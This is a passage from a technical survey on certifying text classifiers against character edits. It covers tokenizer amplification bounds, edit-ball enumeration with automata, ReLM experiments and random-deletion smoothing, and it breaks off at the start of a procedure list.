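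CANINE, a character-level model, was more robust to character noise than three subword models given the same additional training. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. However, CANINE had also been pretrained differently, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole gap.

TokSuite removes that complication. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, the same token budget and the same starting values for any tokens they shared. Only the tokenizer differed. They then asked simple multiple-choice questions, with and without errors in the text, and reported the share of the original accuracy that each model lost. For English the losses included:

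| Tokenizer | All noise | Typos | Deleted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Comma | 11% | 20% | 10% |
| XGLM | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Multilingual BERT | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| Aya | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 15% | 13% |

ByT5 does slightly worse than average on typos and better than average on deletions, so reading bytes does not by itself make a model robust. TokenMonster, the most robust overall, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and looks ahead before choosing a split, but its model was also less accurate on clean questions. The ranking changes a lot from column to column, and the general-knowledge part of the benchmark is built on only 40 questions per language, so small differences deserve little weight. In the other four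 languages, noise lowered accuracy by 21% on average.

Training on noisy text helps, though less evenly than the summary in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* implies. For sentence vectors, replacing half the training pairs with pairs of a clean and a noisy sentence lowered k from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the remaining score at 10% noise from 52% to 59%. The authors also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models for classification, with these accuracies:

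| Model and dataset | Training | Clean text | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG-News | standard | 67% | 67% | 46% |
| | with noise | 68% | 69% | 59% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | standard | 90% | 79% | 57% |
| | with noise | 87% | 77% | 62% |
| 7B, AG-News | standard | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| | with noise | 72% | 73% | 66% |
| 7B, SST-2 | standard | 91% | 83% | 55% |
| | with noise | 91% | 88% | 74% |

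The authors describe clean accuracy as within a point of the baseline, but their figures show that it fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases. In those two cases, noisy training also lowered accuracy at every noise rate up to 20%. The consistent gains come at 30%, where nearly a third of the characters are wrong. A certificate for one or two edits in a 200-character message covers a noise rate of 1% or less.

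### Averages and the worst case

A certificate has to hold for the most damaging edit, which an average can hide. The mean token edit distance over all 281 neighbours of "lower" is 3.1, but the largest is 5. A certificate that used the mean as its amplification constant, even rounded up to 4, could therefore fail to cover "lzower".

Recording the largest distance in a random sample is better but still not enough. If a message has 38,000 neighbours and one is worse than all the others, a random sample of 1,000 misses it 97% of the time. The published averages also come from ordinary text, but an attacker can write unusual strings.

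For a single message and a single edit, a program can find the exact maximum by tokenizing all 38,000 neighbours, without running the network. Doubling that maximum does not give a bound for two edits, because the second edit starts from a changed text, which may have a larger maximum. The amplification constant therefore has to hold for every text, and establishing it requires a proof about the merge rules, not measurements on examples. Nidhögg shows that for the worst dictionaries the constant grows with the square of the number of rules.

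## Bounding how far an edit spreads through byte-pair encoding

Turning a token certificate into a character certificate requires an upper bound on the amplification constant A. For most English text, word length gives a usable bound. If the tokenizer does not split text into words first, the bound must come from the merge rules, and the bounds proved so far for real tokenizers are far too large to use.

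### The length of the word as a bound

An edit that moves none of the pre-tokenizer's cuts changes the tokens of only one piece. Suppose that piece is a word of L single-byte characters. Each token covers at least one character, so the word has at most L tokens before the edit and at most L + 1 after it. The edit distance between two token sequences is at most the length of the longer one. One character edit inside the word therefore causes at most L + 1 token edits, or at most L if it is a substitution or a deletion.

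For "lower" the bound is 6, and the worst character edit under the toy dictionary leads to 5 token edits. Some dictionaries reach the bound. If the only merge rule is a + b, "ab" is one token and "acb" is three, so inserting the "c" leads to 3 = L + 1 token edits.

The argument doesn't use the merge rules, so it also holds for WordPiece and unigram tokenizers that work word by word. Two details affect the count:

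- With a byte-level tokenizer, L is the number of bytes, and inserting a four-byte character raises the bound to L + 4.
- GPT-2's pre-tokenizer puts the space before a word into the same piece. In running text "lower" therefore counts as six characters, and its bound is 7.

Several edits in one word change fewer tokens than the single-edit bound suggests. After k single-byte edits, the word has at most L + k characters, so at most L + k tokens change, rather than k(L + 1). The bounds for edits in different words add up, so for k edits inside words, the number of changed tokens is at most k plus the combined length of the k longest words. For example, GPT-2 splits "the lower bound" into pieces of 3, 6 and 6 characters, so one edit changes at most 7 tokens and two edits change at most 14.

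Words have no maximum length, so this bound is specific to each text. A system can enforce a limit by, for example, rejecting any text with a piece longer than 20 bytes. Then k edits inside words can cause at most 20k token edits.

### Edits that move the cuts

Deleting the space in "lower bound" joins two pieces, so the bound has to cover both. A general bound is the number of bytes from the first changed piece through the last, counted before or after the edit, whichever is larger. In "the lower bound", this stretch has 12 bytes before the deletion and 11 after, so the bound is 12 token edits, compared with 7 for an edit inside a word.

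An edit can spread further in numbers. Some pre-tokenizers split a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so "123456789" becomes 123, 456 and 789. Inserting a 5 at the front changes every group, giving 512, 345, 678 and 9. In a 30-digit number, the same edit can replace ten groups with eleven different ones. Treating the whole number as one word gives a safe bound of 31, whereas treating each group as a separate three-character word gives a bound of 4, which is too low.

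Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, encountered this problem while building a service that reuses the tokens of an earlier request when new text arrives. They tried several rules that limited a change to a fixed distance, and found a counterexample to each. They attribute the failures to digit grouping, patterns that look ahead past whitespace, and patterns that absorb newlines. For every request, their service instead searches a window of text for a cut that the new text cannot move, and widens the window if it finds none. The first window was enough for 56,049 of 56,052 additions in replayed traffic from coding agents. Long-range changes are evidently rare in ordinary use, but a certificate also has to cover text that an adversary wrote to cause them.

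In the worst case, a pre-tokenizer's pattern can let a one-character edit change every cut. Dalirrooyfard and Ye (2026), in *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, give the pattern a\*b, which matches any number of a's followed by a b. If a pre-tokenizer uses this pattern and otherwise cuts off single letters, "aaaa" is four pieces but "aaaab" is one. Edits to special tokens can also spread. An end-of-text marker is a single token, but if one of its letters is missing, the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text and may join parts of it to the neighbouring pieces.

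Some text has no word splits. Berglund and van der Merwe give the examples of Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, and program code stripped of unnecessary spaces. A Chinese clause of 20 characters without punctuation takes about 60 bytes, so the bound for one edit is above 60. SuperBPE, which merges across splits, weakens the bound for English too.

Speed used to be one reason for keeping the pre-tokenizer. Jiang and Gong note that OpenAI's tiktoken library relies on it to limit the time spent merging. They argue that their faster algorithm lets developers remove steps that serve only this purpose. Removing the pre-tokenizer may be fine for speed, but it also removes the word-length bound.

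### What appended text can change

Without a pre-tokenizer, the whole text is one piece, so any bound tighter than the text's length has to come from the merge rules. An edit in the middle of the text affects the tokens on its two sides differently, because it changes only what follows the earlier tokens and only what precedes the later ones.

Berglund and van der Merwe showed that appending any text changes at most the last m tokens when the dictionary is proper and has m rules. This is because the rules take effect in order of rank, and each rule can extend the change across at most one more token boundary.

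A dictionary of four rules shows that the limit is exact:

1. e + r → er
2. w + er → wer
3. o + wer → ower
4. l + ower → lower

The string "lowe" has four tokens because no rule applies to it. Appending "r" triggers all four rules in turn, and each merges one more of the original tokens until only `lower` is left. Real tokenizers do this on a smaller scale. Zhang and Cao show that Llama 3.1's tokenizer has one token for " pipe" and another for " pipeline", so appending "line" to text ending in " pipe" replaces its last token.

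For GPT-2, which has 50,000 rules and tokens of up to 128 bytes, the theorem allows an edit to change tokens as far as 6.4 million bytes before it. Nidhögg computed the exact reach as 129 bytes, so any token that ends at least 129 bytes before an edit is unchanged. The string that attains this value involves a chain of 67 rules.

### What text in front can change

The other side has no such limit. Berglund and van der Merwe give a dictionary with the rules `c + ab`, `ab + c` and `a + b`, in that order. The text `abcabcabc` becomes `abc`, `abc`, `abc`. With one more `c` in front, the first rule applies as soon as an `ab` appears, and the result is `cab`, `cab`, `cab`, `c`. The two sequences have no token in common, however many times `abc` repeats.

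This dictionary isn't proper, because its first two rules use `ab`, which only the third rule makes. A tokenizer trained by counting pairs wouldn't learn these rules in that order. Berglund and van der Merwe suspected from random tests that the effect is often finite, but left open how to tell when it is.

Nidhögg answered the question by separating two effects. An edit can shift the token boundaries, and it can change the sequence of tokens. The dictionary with the single rule a + a shows the difference:

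| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| aaaaaa | aa, aa, aa |
| aaaaaaa | aa, aa, aa, a |

If the extra `a` is at the front, each original letter now belongs to a token that starts one place earlier or later than before, so every boundary moves, however long the string is. But the token sequences differ only by the `a` at the end, so the token edit distance is 1.

Boundary shifts matter to a program that reuses stored tokens, because it can stop retokenizing only when the old and new boundaries meet. All later tokens are then the same. A certificate that counts token edits, however, depends only on how the token sequence changes.

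Unlimited boundary shifts occurred in 370 of the 484 small dictionaries that Nidhögg examined, but the number of token edits per character edit is bounded in all 484.

### The ordering condition

That bound depends on what Nidhögg calls the ordering condition, which requires every rule that makes a token to come before every rule that uses it. The toy dictionary satisfies it because rule 1 makes `lo` before rule 2 uses it, and rules 2 and 3 make `low` and `er` before rule 4 joins them. Under this condition, the tokenizer can go through the list once, applying each rule from left to right wherever it fits.

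Given m rules that satisfy the condition, one character edit costs at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2

token edits. The proof compares the two token sequences after each rule. They consist of stretches that match and gaps where they differ. The size of a gap is the number of tokens on its longer side, and the sizes of all gaps together are an upper bound on the edit distance.

A single-character edit starts with one gap of size 1. If there are g gaps, applying the next rule adds at most g + 1 to their total size. A rule can also add one gap, but only if it joins a token to a copy of itself, so there are at most i gaps before rule i. The total size after all m rules is therefore at most 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1), which is (m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

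A rule of the form t + t, here called a doubling rule, can open a new gap far from the edit. It pairs identical tokens from the left, so any unpaired token is left at the right end of the run. With the rules a + a and aa + aa, a text of eleven a's becomes aaaa, aaaa, aa, a. Inserting a b after the third a gives aa, a, b, aaaa, aaaa. The leftover tokens aa and a move from the end of the text to just before the b, so inserting one character results in five token edits.

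For large m, no bound that depends only on the number of rules can be much tighter. For every m ≥ 7, Nidhögg constructs a dictionary with m rules in which one insertion causes (m² + 11m + 20)/10 token edits, rounded down, which is about 250 million for 50,000 rules.

A smaller upper bound requires more information about the rules. If r of the m rules are doubling rules, the bound is 2m + 1 + rm − r(r + 1)/2. If no doubling rule ever has two adjacent copies of its token to merge, the bound is 1 + 3k/2, rounded up, where k is the number of rules that apply to at least one text.

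### When the condition fails

A dictionary can be proper and still fail the ordering condition, because a proper dictionary may contain a second rule that makes the same token later. Nidhögg gives an example with six rules:

1. a + a
2. a + b
3. a + ab
4. b + aab
5. aab + b
6. aa + b

The dictionary is proper because rule 3 can make `aab` before rules 4 and 5 use it. But rule 6 also makes `aab`, too late for those two rules. The text `aabbaabb` becomes `aabb`, `aabb`, but with an extra `b` in front it becomes `baab`, `baab`, `b`.

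In the original text, rule 6 makes the first `aab`, and rule 5 joins it to the b after it. In the edited text, a free b also comes before the `aab`. Rule 4 has priority over rule 5, so it joins the `aab` to that b instead. This leaves the b after the `aab` free for the next block, where the same thing happens. If the text has n blocks, the edit causes n + 1 token edits. No finite amplification constant therefore holds for all n, and a token certificate with any finite radius gives a character radius of zero.

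Anyone who edits a merge list by hand should therefore check the condition again. If it fails, the constant may still be finite. Nidhögg gives a procedure that decides whether it is, for any dictionary, in time polynomial in the total length of the rules. But the procedure works on a graph, and the program that builds it ran out of memory on GPT-2's list beyond the first 800 merges.

### The constants for the toy dictionary and for real tokenizers

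For the toy dictionary and GPT-2, the bounds come out as follows:

| Information used | Toy dictionary | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 15 | 1,250,075,001 |
| Number of rules and doubling rules | 9 | 12,270,111 |
| No doubling rule can apply | 7 | not applicable |
| Exact constant | 5 | not known |

Counting by hand gives the exact value for the toy dictionary. Its rules only join letters that follow each other in the order l, o, w, e, r, and these five letters are all different. Any text therefore splits in exactly one way into runs such as "lower", "owe" or "er", and no merge crosses from one run to the next. An edit can only cut, join, lengthen or shorten these runs. The largest value across all possible cases is 5, which occurs when "lower" is changed to "lzower".

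The general bounds for GPT-2 are too large to be useful for certification. A text of n bytes has at most n tokens, and even the smaller bound is tighter than that limit only for texts longer than 12 million bytes.

Nidhögg also examined the merge tables cl100k and o200k from OpenAI's tiktoken library and the merge table of Meta's Llama 3. None of these figures account for the pre-tokenizer. The last column is the bound that accounts for the doubling rules.

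| Merge table | Rules | Doubling rules | First doubling rule | Bound on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 244 | rule 42, l + l | 12.3 million |
| cl100k | 100,000 | 305 | rule 1, two spaces | 30.7 million |
| o200k | 199,742 | 513 | rule 1, two spaces | 102.7 million |
| Llama 3, derived list | 127,066 | 454 | rule 1, two spaces | 57.8 million |

Each of these doubling rules can apply, so one edit can shift boundaries without limit under all four lists in the table. With cl100k, inserting a space before a run of spaces is enough. The number of token edits is still finite because all four lists satisfy the ordering condition.

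For Llama 3, though, the condition holds only for a merge list that Nidhögg derived from the ranks of the model's tokens. The published merge list fails it at the second rule, which joins one space to three spaces well before any rule makes the three-space token. The derived list also tokenizes 110 of 127,744 vocabulary entries differently from tiktoken's merge procedure, which agrees with the published list. The bound of 57.8 million therefore doesn't apply to the real Llama 3 tokenizer.

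Nidhögg reports measurements on GPT-2 but not GPT-2's amplification constant, and the exact values in its main text are all for tiny dictionaries. For proper, ordered dictionaries with one, two, three, four and five rules on a two-letter alphabet, the largest constants are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, respectively. The computation for five rules covered 308,816 dictionaries, took hours and needed up to 42 GB of memory. The true constants of production tokenizers could be far below the proven bounds.

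### From a token radius to a character radius

Any text within k character edits of the original can be reached by at most k single-character edits, each of which changes the token sequence by at most A token edits. By the triangle inequality, the two token sequences are at most kA token edits apart, so a token radius of r gives a character radius of r/A, rounded down.

Suppose a method such as random deletion has certified a radius of 6 tokens for a classifier that uses the toy tokenizer. The character radius is 1 with the exact constant of 5, but 0 with the general bound of 7. Proving a smaller constant can therefore improve the character certificate without changing the classifier or its token certificate. Whitespace-separated words, treated as tokens, have a constant of 2 and would give a character radius of 3.

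With the word-length bound, one can skip the division and add up the maximum token changes for the given text. With GPT-2's pieces, a token radius of 14 covers any two single-byte edits inside the words of "the lower bound". It also covers one edit that may affect a space, because such an edit changes at most 12 tokens. The word-length bound is the practical choice for ordinary English because it needs only the pre-tokenizer's cuts, not the merge rules. It is also not extremely loose, since Tao and colleagues found that one random substitution changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while the bound for a five-letter word with its space is 6.

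### Several edits in the same word

A program can often find a smaller constant for one text by tokenizing all its neighbours, but this local constant holds only for a single edit.

A dictionary with five rules shows how badly multiplying it can fail:

1. u + n → un
2. un + t → unt
3. unt + i → unti
4. unti + e → untie
5. untie + d → untied

The word "tied" has four tokens, t, i, e and d. All merges depend on rule 1, which requires both a u and an n. One edit can add only one of them, so no rule applies to any neighbour of "tied". Each one-character edit therefore changes the token sequence by exactly one token edit, and the local constant is 1. But two insertions turn "tied" into "untied", which is a single token at a token edit distance of 4 from the original.

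A certificate with a radius of 3 tokens doesn't cover the two insertions that make "untied", although dividing that radius by the local constant would give a character radius of 3.

The division is valid only if the constant holds for every text along the chain of edits. Otherwise the program has to recompute the bound for each number of edits, either by tokenizing every text within two edits, then three, and so on, or by using L + k. For "tied" and two edits, L + k gives 6, which is above 4.

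Edits in different words don't have this problem if the cuts stay in place. Edits to one word then don't change the tokens of any other, so the program can compute the worst-case effect on each word of one edit, two edits and so on. It then finds the way of dividing the k edits among the words that has the largest total effect.

### Longest-match tokenizers

The ordering condition doesn't apply to longest-match tokenizers such as WordPiece, but *Certified Splitting* (Nidhögg, 2026) proves other limits for them. If every token has at most L bytes, substituting the byte at position p doesn't move any token boundary at or before position p − L + 1, so the effect extends fewer than L bytes to the left.

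To the right of an edit, the effect extends no further than the next anchor, a position where the surrounding bytes force a token to start, whatever the rest of the text. With the vocabulary ab and b, every a is an anchor because a appears only at the start of a token, but a b is not, because it may be the second letter of ab. For a given set of anchors, Nidhögg can determine whether the gaps between them have a maximum length.

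When a longest-match tokenizer runs over whole texts, one edit can change the entire token sequence, so the tokenizer may have no finite amplification constant. For example, with the vocabulary a, b, c, abc and cab, longest match splits "abcabcabc" into abc, abc, abc. Adding a c at the front changes the split to cab, cab, cab, c, as it does with the badly ordered BPE dictionary.

The limit on the left also holds only if the tokenizer can still split the edited text into vocabulary entries. With the small WordPiece vocabulary from earlier, "abbbbbbcdz" has nine tokens: a, six times ##b, ##c and ##dz. Changing the final z to an a leaves a d that no entry covers, so the unknown-word token replaces all nine. The word-length bound still holds, because this change takes nine token edits and a substitution in a ten-letter word can take at most ten.

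## Listing every tokenization inside the edit ball

A certificate doesn't need an amplification constant if a program checks every text in the edit ball. The program generates each edited text, runs it through the real tokenizer and network, and compares the label with the original one. The certificate holds if all the labels agree, and the program can stop as soon as one differs. This works with any tokenizer, even one with badly ordered merge rules, because the program runs the tokenizer instead of relying on a theory of how it behaves. The drawback is that the program has to check many texts.

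### The cost of checking every text

For a text of n characters over an alphabet of q characters, the ball of radius 1 contains at most n(2q − 1) + q + 1 texts, including the original. Checking them all takes roughly 2nq runs of the network. Longer texts take more compute because they have more neighbours and each run takes longer.

At radius 2 the number is about (2nq)²/2, and at radius k it is about (2nq)^k/k! if k is much smaller than n. The times below assume a network that classifies 1,000 texts per second.

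| Text | Alphabet | Texts at radius 1 | Texts at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lower" | 26 letters | 282 (under a second) | 36,161 (36 seconds) |
| 200 characters | 95 ASCII characters | 38,000 (38 seconds) | 716 million (8 days) |
| 200 characters | 130,000 Unicode characters | 52 million (14 hours) | 1.4 quadrillion (43,000 years) |

Radius 1 is therefore practical for short messages over a small alphabet. Rejecting or replacing unusual characters before classification cuts the computation needed to check a system's certificates by a factor of more than a thousand.

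### Reusing the tokens of unchanged words

Tokenizing the edited texts takes much less computation with a pre-tokenizer. If an edit doesn't change where the pre-tokenizer splits the text, the program can retokenize the edited word and copy the tokens of all the others. In a 200-character message, it then processes about six characters per edited text instead of 200. If the edit does change the splits, the program has to retokenize everything from the first changed piece through the last.

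The reduction is larger at radius 2. Edits in two different words don't affect each other's tokens, so the program can tokenize the variants of each word once and combine the results. With a 95-character alphabet, a five-letter word has 499,151 variants within two edits, and a 200-character message contains about 33 such words. Apart from edits that join neighbouring words, the program tokenizes about 16 million short strings instead of 716 million whole messages.

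But this doesn't reduce the number of network runs, because each combination of variants is a different input. A network that processes tokens strictly from left to right can reuse its results for the tokens before the edit, which saves about half the work on average. In a network like BERT, where every token influences every other, one new token changes the results at all positions.

### The Levenshtein automaton

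The texts in a ball are nearly identical, so a list of them repeats most of the same letters. A finite automaton can store the shared parts once. It consists of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a symbol, and it accepts a string if the string's symbols lead from the start state to a final state. A Levenshtein automaton accepts exactly the strings within a given edit distance of one text.

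For "lower" at distance 1, picture two rows of six states. A state (i, e) means that i letters of "lower" are done and e edits have happened, so the upper row has e = 0 and the lower row e = 1. Four kinds of arrow connect them:

- A matching letter leads one place to the right in the same row.
- An inserted letter leads straight down.
- A substituted letter leads down and one place to the right.
- A deletion also leads down and to the right, but consumes no letter.

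The automaton starts at (0, 0), and its final states are (5, 0) and (5, 1). Its 12 states represent all 282 strings. In general, a text of n characters with up to k edits needs (n + 1)(k + 1) states, so 603 states represent the 716 million texts within two edits of a 200-character message.

In this version, several paths can spell the same string. A standard conversion produces a deterministic automaton, in which each string has only one path. It has more states, but for a fixed k their number still grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

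### From letters to tokens

The network needs tokens, so the next step is to replace the letters on the arrows. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2023), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, do this with shortcuts. Wherever a path spells a vocabulary entry, their program adds one arrow with that token from the beginning of the path to its end. For "lower", part of the result looks like this:

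| From | Token | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | lower | (5, 0) | all five letters match |
| (0, 0) | lo | (2, 0) | two letters match |
| (2, 0) | z | (3, 1) | z replaces w |
| (2, 0) | z | (2, 1) | z comes before w |
| (2, 1) | w | (3, 1) | w matches |
| (3, 1) | er | (5, 1) | the last two letters match |

The arrows `lo`, `z`, `er` spell "lozer", and `lo`, `z`, `w`, `er` spell "lozwer". The arrow that deletes the w goes from (2, 0) to (3, 1) and has no token, so `lo`, `er` spell "loer".

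Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, get the same set by composing two machines, which means feeding the output of the first into the second. The first here is the Levenshtein automaton. The second is a transducer, an automaton whose arrows carry an output as well as an input. It reads the letters of a vocabulary entry one by one, outputs the token, and returns to its start for the next entry. Dropping the letters from the combined machine leaves an automaton over tokens.

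The original single-letter arrows remain, so this automaton accepts every tokenization of each string, including `l`, `o`, `w`, `e`, `r` for "lower". It accepts 1,111 token sequences for the 282 strings, about four per string.

### Keeping only canonical tokenizations

To describe only what the tokenizer outputs, the automaton must exclude the other 829 sequences. With the toy dictionary, checking adjacent pairs is enough. The only pairs that fail are the four merge rules: `l` before `o`, `lo` before `w`, `e` before `r`, and `low` before `er`. An automaton that tracks the last token can block these pairs, which leaves 282 sequences. Of the seven spellings of "lower", only the single token contains no blocked pair.

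Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024), in *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, start from the automaton over letters instead and apply the merge rules one at a time. For the rule l + o, their algorithm finds a state with an `l` arrow to a second state, which has an `o` arrow to a third. It adds an `lo` arrow from the first state to the third. Then it copies the second state without the `o` arrow, and makes every `l` arrow that led to the original lead to the copy instead. The automaton can still read "lzower", but it can no longer read `l` and then `o` as separate tokens. The algorithm applies each later rule in the same way to the updated automaton.

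Berglund and colleagues prove that copying states for m rules adds at most tm states, where t is the largest number of different states that any one symbol leads into at the start. An automaton that accepts every string needs only one state, so t is 1, and the automaton of all canonical sequences built from it has at most m + 1 states, or 50,001 for GPT-2. The proof requires a proper dictionary. For one improper dictionary, their construction can produce an automaton that matches neither the SentencePiece nor the Hugging Face procedure.

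Cognetta and Okazaki turn each merge rule into a small transducer with three states. The one for l + o holds back an `l` until the next symbol arrives. It outputs `lo` if that symbol is an `o`, and otherwise releases the `l` unchanged. Composing these transducers in order of rank reproduces the tokenizer. By the usual estimate, each rule triples the size of the result, which would make it too large to use after 30 rules. But Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the size stays polynomial if the program simplifies the automaton after each step.

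They also build a transducer for longest-match tokenizers such as WordPiece. Their vocabulary always includes every individual character, so the construction needs an extension to cover WordPiece's unknown-word token. For unigram tokenizers, they provide only the automaton of all spellings, and finding the most probable spelling requires a separate search.

### How fast the construction is

In the journal version, Cognetta and Okazaki (2025) timed the construction on an edit ball, using an input automaton that accepts the nearly 90,000 strings within one edit of any of 100 words. They compared two methods, the first of which applies all merge rules in turn. The second is a shortcut that builds the automaton of all canonical sequences once, stores it, and intersects it with the automaton of all spellings of each new input.

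| Vocabulary | All merge rules in turn | With the stored automaton | Size of the stored automaton | Size in compact form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16.1 s | 0.19 s | 62 MB | 2.4 MB |
| 8,000 | 43.4 s | 0.24 s | 318 MB | 16 MB |
| 16,000 | 103.4 s | 0.38 s | 1.3 GB | 70 MB |
| 32,000 | 228.6 s | 0.45 s | 4.5 GB | 450 MB |

For each token, the compact form stores the tokens that may not follow it. GPT-2's vocabulary is larger than any in the table, and newer models have vocabularies several times the size of GPT-2's. *Language Models over Canonical Bytepair Encodings* gives a simpler test that checks a sequence token by token without a stored automaton.

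Tokenizing the 90,000 strings one by one would take at least 9 seconds by Cognetta and Okazaki's estimate, about 20 times as long as the automaton method. But tokenizing takes only a small part of the time needed for a certificate. At 1,000 texts per second, the network would need another 90 seconds to process the same strings, and the automaton method doesn't reduce that time. For a single paragraph, the automaton method was 70 times slower than Hugging Face's tokenizer at the largest vocabulary.

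The pre-tokenizer is a bigger obstacle in practice. Cognetta and Okazaki warn that the preprocessing in modern tokenizers may not be expressible as a finite-state transducer. An automaton built from the merge rules alone can contain tokens that cross the pre-tokenizer's cuts, so it can miss the sequence the real tokenizer returns. A certificate based on it would be unsound. If the edits leave all cuts in place, building one automaton per word avoids the problem.

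### What ReLM does with these automata

ReLM, a system by Kuchnik and colleagues, searches for strings that a language model is likely to generate. The user specifies the set of candidate strings with a regular expression, and ReLM searches the corresponding token automaton. A Levenshtein automaton can first expand the set to include all strings within one character edit, and chaining two of these automata extends this to two edits.

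One experiment used ReLM to test whether GPT-2 XL associates professions with gender. Allowing one character edit in the sentence reversed the association for art and business. Another experiment tried to make the model complete insults found in text like its training data. Allowing edits and all tokenizations produced 2.5 times as many successes as using only exact text and canonical tokens. Both results show that single-character edits can change a model's behaviour, but neither certifies robustness, because ReLM samples strings or searches for the most probable ones, while a certificate has to rule out every exception.

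The sampling experiment also showed that testing a classifier on random edits can oversample edits near the start of the text. If a program chooses uniformly among the arrows at each state, it almost always picks an edit early on, because only one arrow continues without an edit. In ReLM, 80% of the edits fell within the first six of about 20 characters. Kuchnik and colleagues corrected this by weighting each arrow by the number of complete paths that continue from it. With a deterministic automaton over characters, the same count gives the number of texts in the ball without listing them.

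The paper describes the canonical tokenization as, in practice, the shortest one, but a certificate can't rely on this. With the merge rules b + c, a + b and c + d, in that order, the tokenizer splits "abcd" into `a`, `bc`, `d`, although `ab`, `cd` is shorter. An automaton that keeps only the shortest tokenization would leave out the one the network actually receives. The paper's proposal to apply the merges in order of rank avoids this mistake.

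Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated three of the ReLM experiments on smaller samples. In their replication, ReLM found valid web addresses in GPT-2's output about 10 times as fast as random sampling, compared with 15 times in the original. Adamson and Song did not test character edits. They suggest handling misspellings by turning the token automaton into a Levenshtein automaton, but edits at that stage would change whole tokens. Counting character edits requires applying the Levenshtein step before converting characters to tokens.

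### All spellings or only canonical ones

A certificate that covers all spellings is sound, because the canonical ones are among them. For "lower", the possible descriptions of the network's inputs compare as follows:

| Description | Token sequences |
|---|---|
| Allowed tokens listed by position | 154,309 |
| The same, with separate lists for each length | 38,589 |
| Automaton of all spellings | 1,111 |
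| Automaton of canonical tokenizations | 282 |

The extra 829 sequences can still make the proof fail. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for every multi-letter token, subtracts 0.2 for every single-letter token, and outputs "spam" if the total is positive. "lower" scores 1. The lowest-scoring canonical sequences within one edit, such as `l`, `z`, `o`, `w`, `er`, score 0.2, so the label holds for all 282 strings. But "lzower" split into six single letters scores −1.2, so a verifier that covers all tokenizations would return "not certified" because of an input that no typed text can produce.

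The outputs of real networks also depend on tokenization. In ReLM's gender experiment, sampling from all tokenizations instead of canonical ones made "art" the most common profession for both men and women. Kuchnik and colleagues traced this partly to a non-canonical tokenization of "trained", after which the model was more likely to produce words such as "artificial". Since networks train mostly on canonical sequences, their labels on other tokenizations are likely to be less stable, and the gap between the two certificates could be large.

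Covering every tokenization has two advantages. First, the certificate also protects systems that accept token IDs, where an adversary can choose the tokenization. Second, the certificate's soundness depends on far less of the tokenizer. As long as tokenization is lossless, the tokenizer's actual output is among those covered, whatever the merge rules or pre-tokenizer do, so the verifier needs only the vocabulary, plus any normalization and special tokens. Covering every tokenization is therefore the safe choice when the pre-tokenizer is too complicated to model exactly.

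### Bounding the network over all paths

Even the exact automaton describes only the network's inputs. A certificate also needs the network's smallest margin over all paths from the start state to a final state, or a lower bound on that margin.

The automaton also solves this problem for the spam classifier above. Each token adds a fixed amount to the score, so we can use that amount as the length of the token's arrow, and the smallest total is then the length of the shortest path. The computation grows with the number of arrows, not the number of texts, which would make radius 2 or 3 easy even for a long message.

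In a Transformer, the effect of a token depends on its position and on all the other tokens. Two paths that meet in the same automaton state can therefore lead to different scores for the same remaining tokens, which fixed arrow lengths cannot represent. ReLM also faces this problem. It searches for probable strings with a shortest-path algorithm, but has to run the model separately for each beginning. It can discard beginnings to which the model assigns too low a probability. A classifier provides no similar basis for stopping early, because the last token can still change the label.

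A verifier could give up exactness and store, for each automaton state, limits on the vectors that the network may have computed by then. That suits a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and carries a single vector forward. Whenever paths meet, the verifier would widen the limits to include all of them, which would loosen the bound. For a Transformer, it would also need to bound how tokens along a path influence each other.

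No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to bound a neural text classifier over all paths of a token automaton. The closest is *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), which constructs automata that check the relation between a network's inputs and outputs bit by bit, but these networks take a fixed number of numerical inputs rather than token sequences of varying length. For now, an exact certificate for a subword Transformer requires running the network on every distinct token sequence in the ball.

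## Certifying by random deletion before the tokenizer runs

Randomized smoothing runs the model a few thousand times instead of checking every text in the edit ball, and the number of runs does not grow with the radius. But the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty, and it applies to a new classifier built around the original one.

The base classifier is the original model, including its tokenizer. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. RS-Del and CERT-ED make each copy by deleting each unit of the text (a byte, a character or a word) with a fixed probability p.

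### Why the tokenizer drops out of the proof

Suppose the units are whitespace-separated words. Deleting the second word from either "the lower bound" or "the lozer bound" leaves "the bound", so the tokenizer returns the same tokens and the network gives the same label.

The proof relies only on the fact that identical strings get identical labels. It assumes nothing about merge rules, pre-tokenizers or unknown-word tokens, so it also holds for a tokenizer with no finite amplification constant. It doesn't require access to the model's internals either. As Huang and colleagues point out for RS-Del, sending queries to an online service is enough.

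This works only if the deletion comes before the tokenizer. Deleting the model's tokens instead would certify a token radius, and one would then have to divide that by the amplification constant to get a character radius.

The copy must also depend only on the surviving units. If the program left a gap for each deleted word, an inserted word would add a gap to every copy, and the copies of the two texts would never match. The method therefore joins the remaining words with single spaces.

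Any step before the deletion can turn one edit into several. For example, suppose a system cuts messages to their first 300 words and then deletes at random. Inserting a word at the front pushes the 300th word out, so one word edit becomes two. Cutting each copy to length after the deletion avoids this.

### The procedure

With the sample sizes that Huang and colleagues use for CERT-ED, certifying one text takes five steps:

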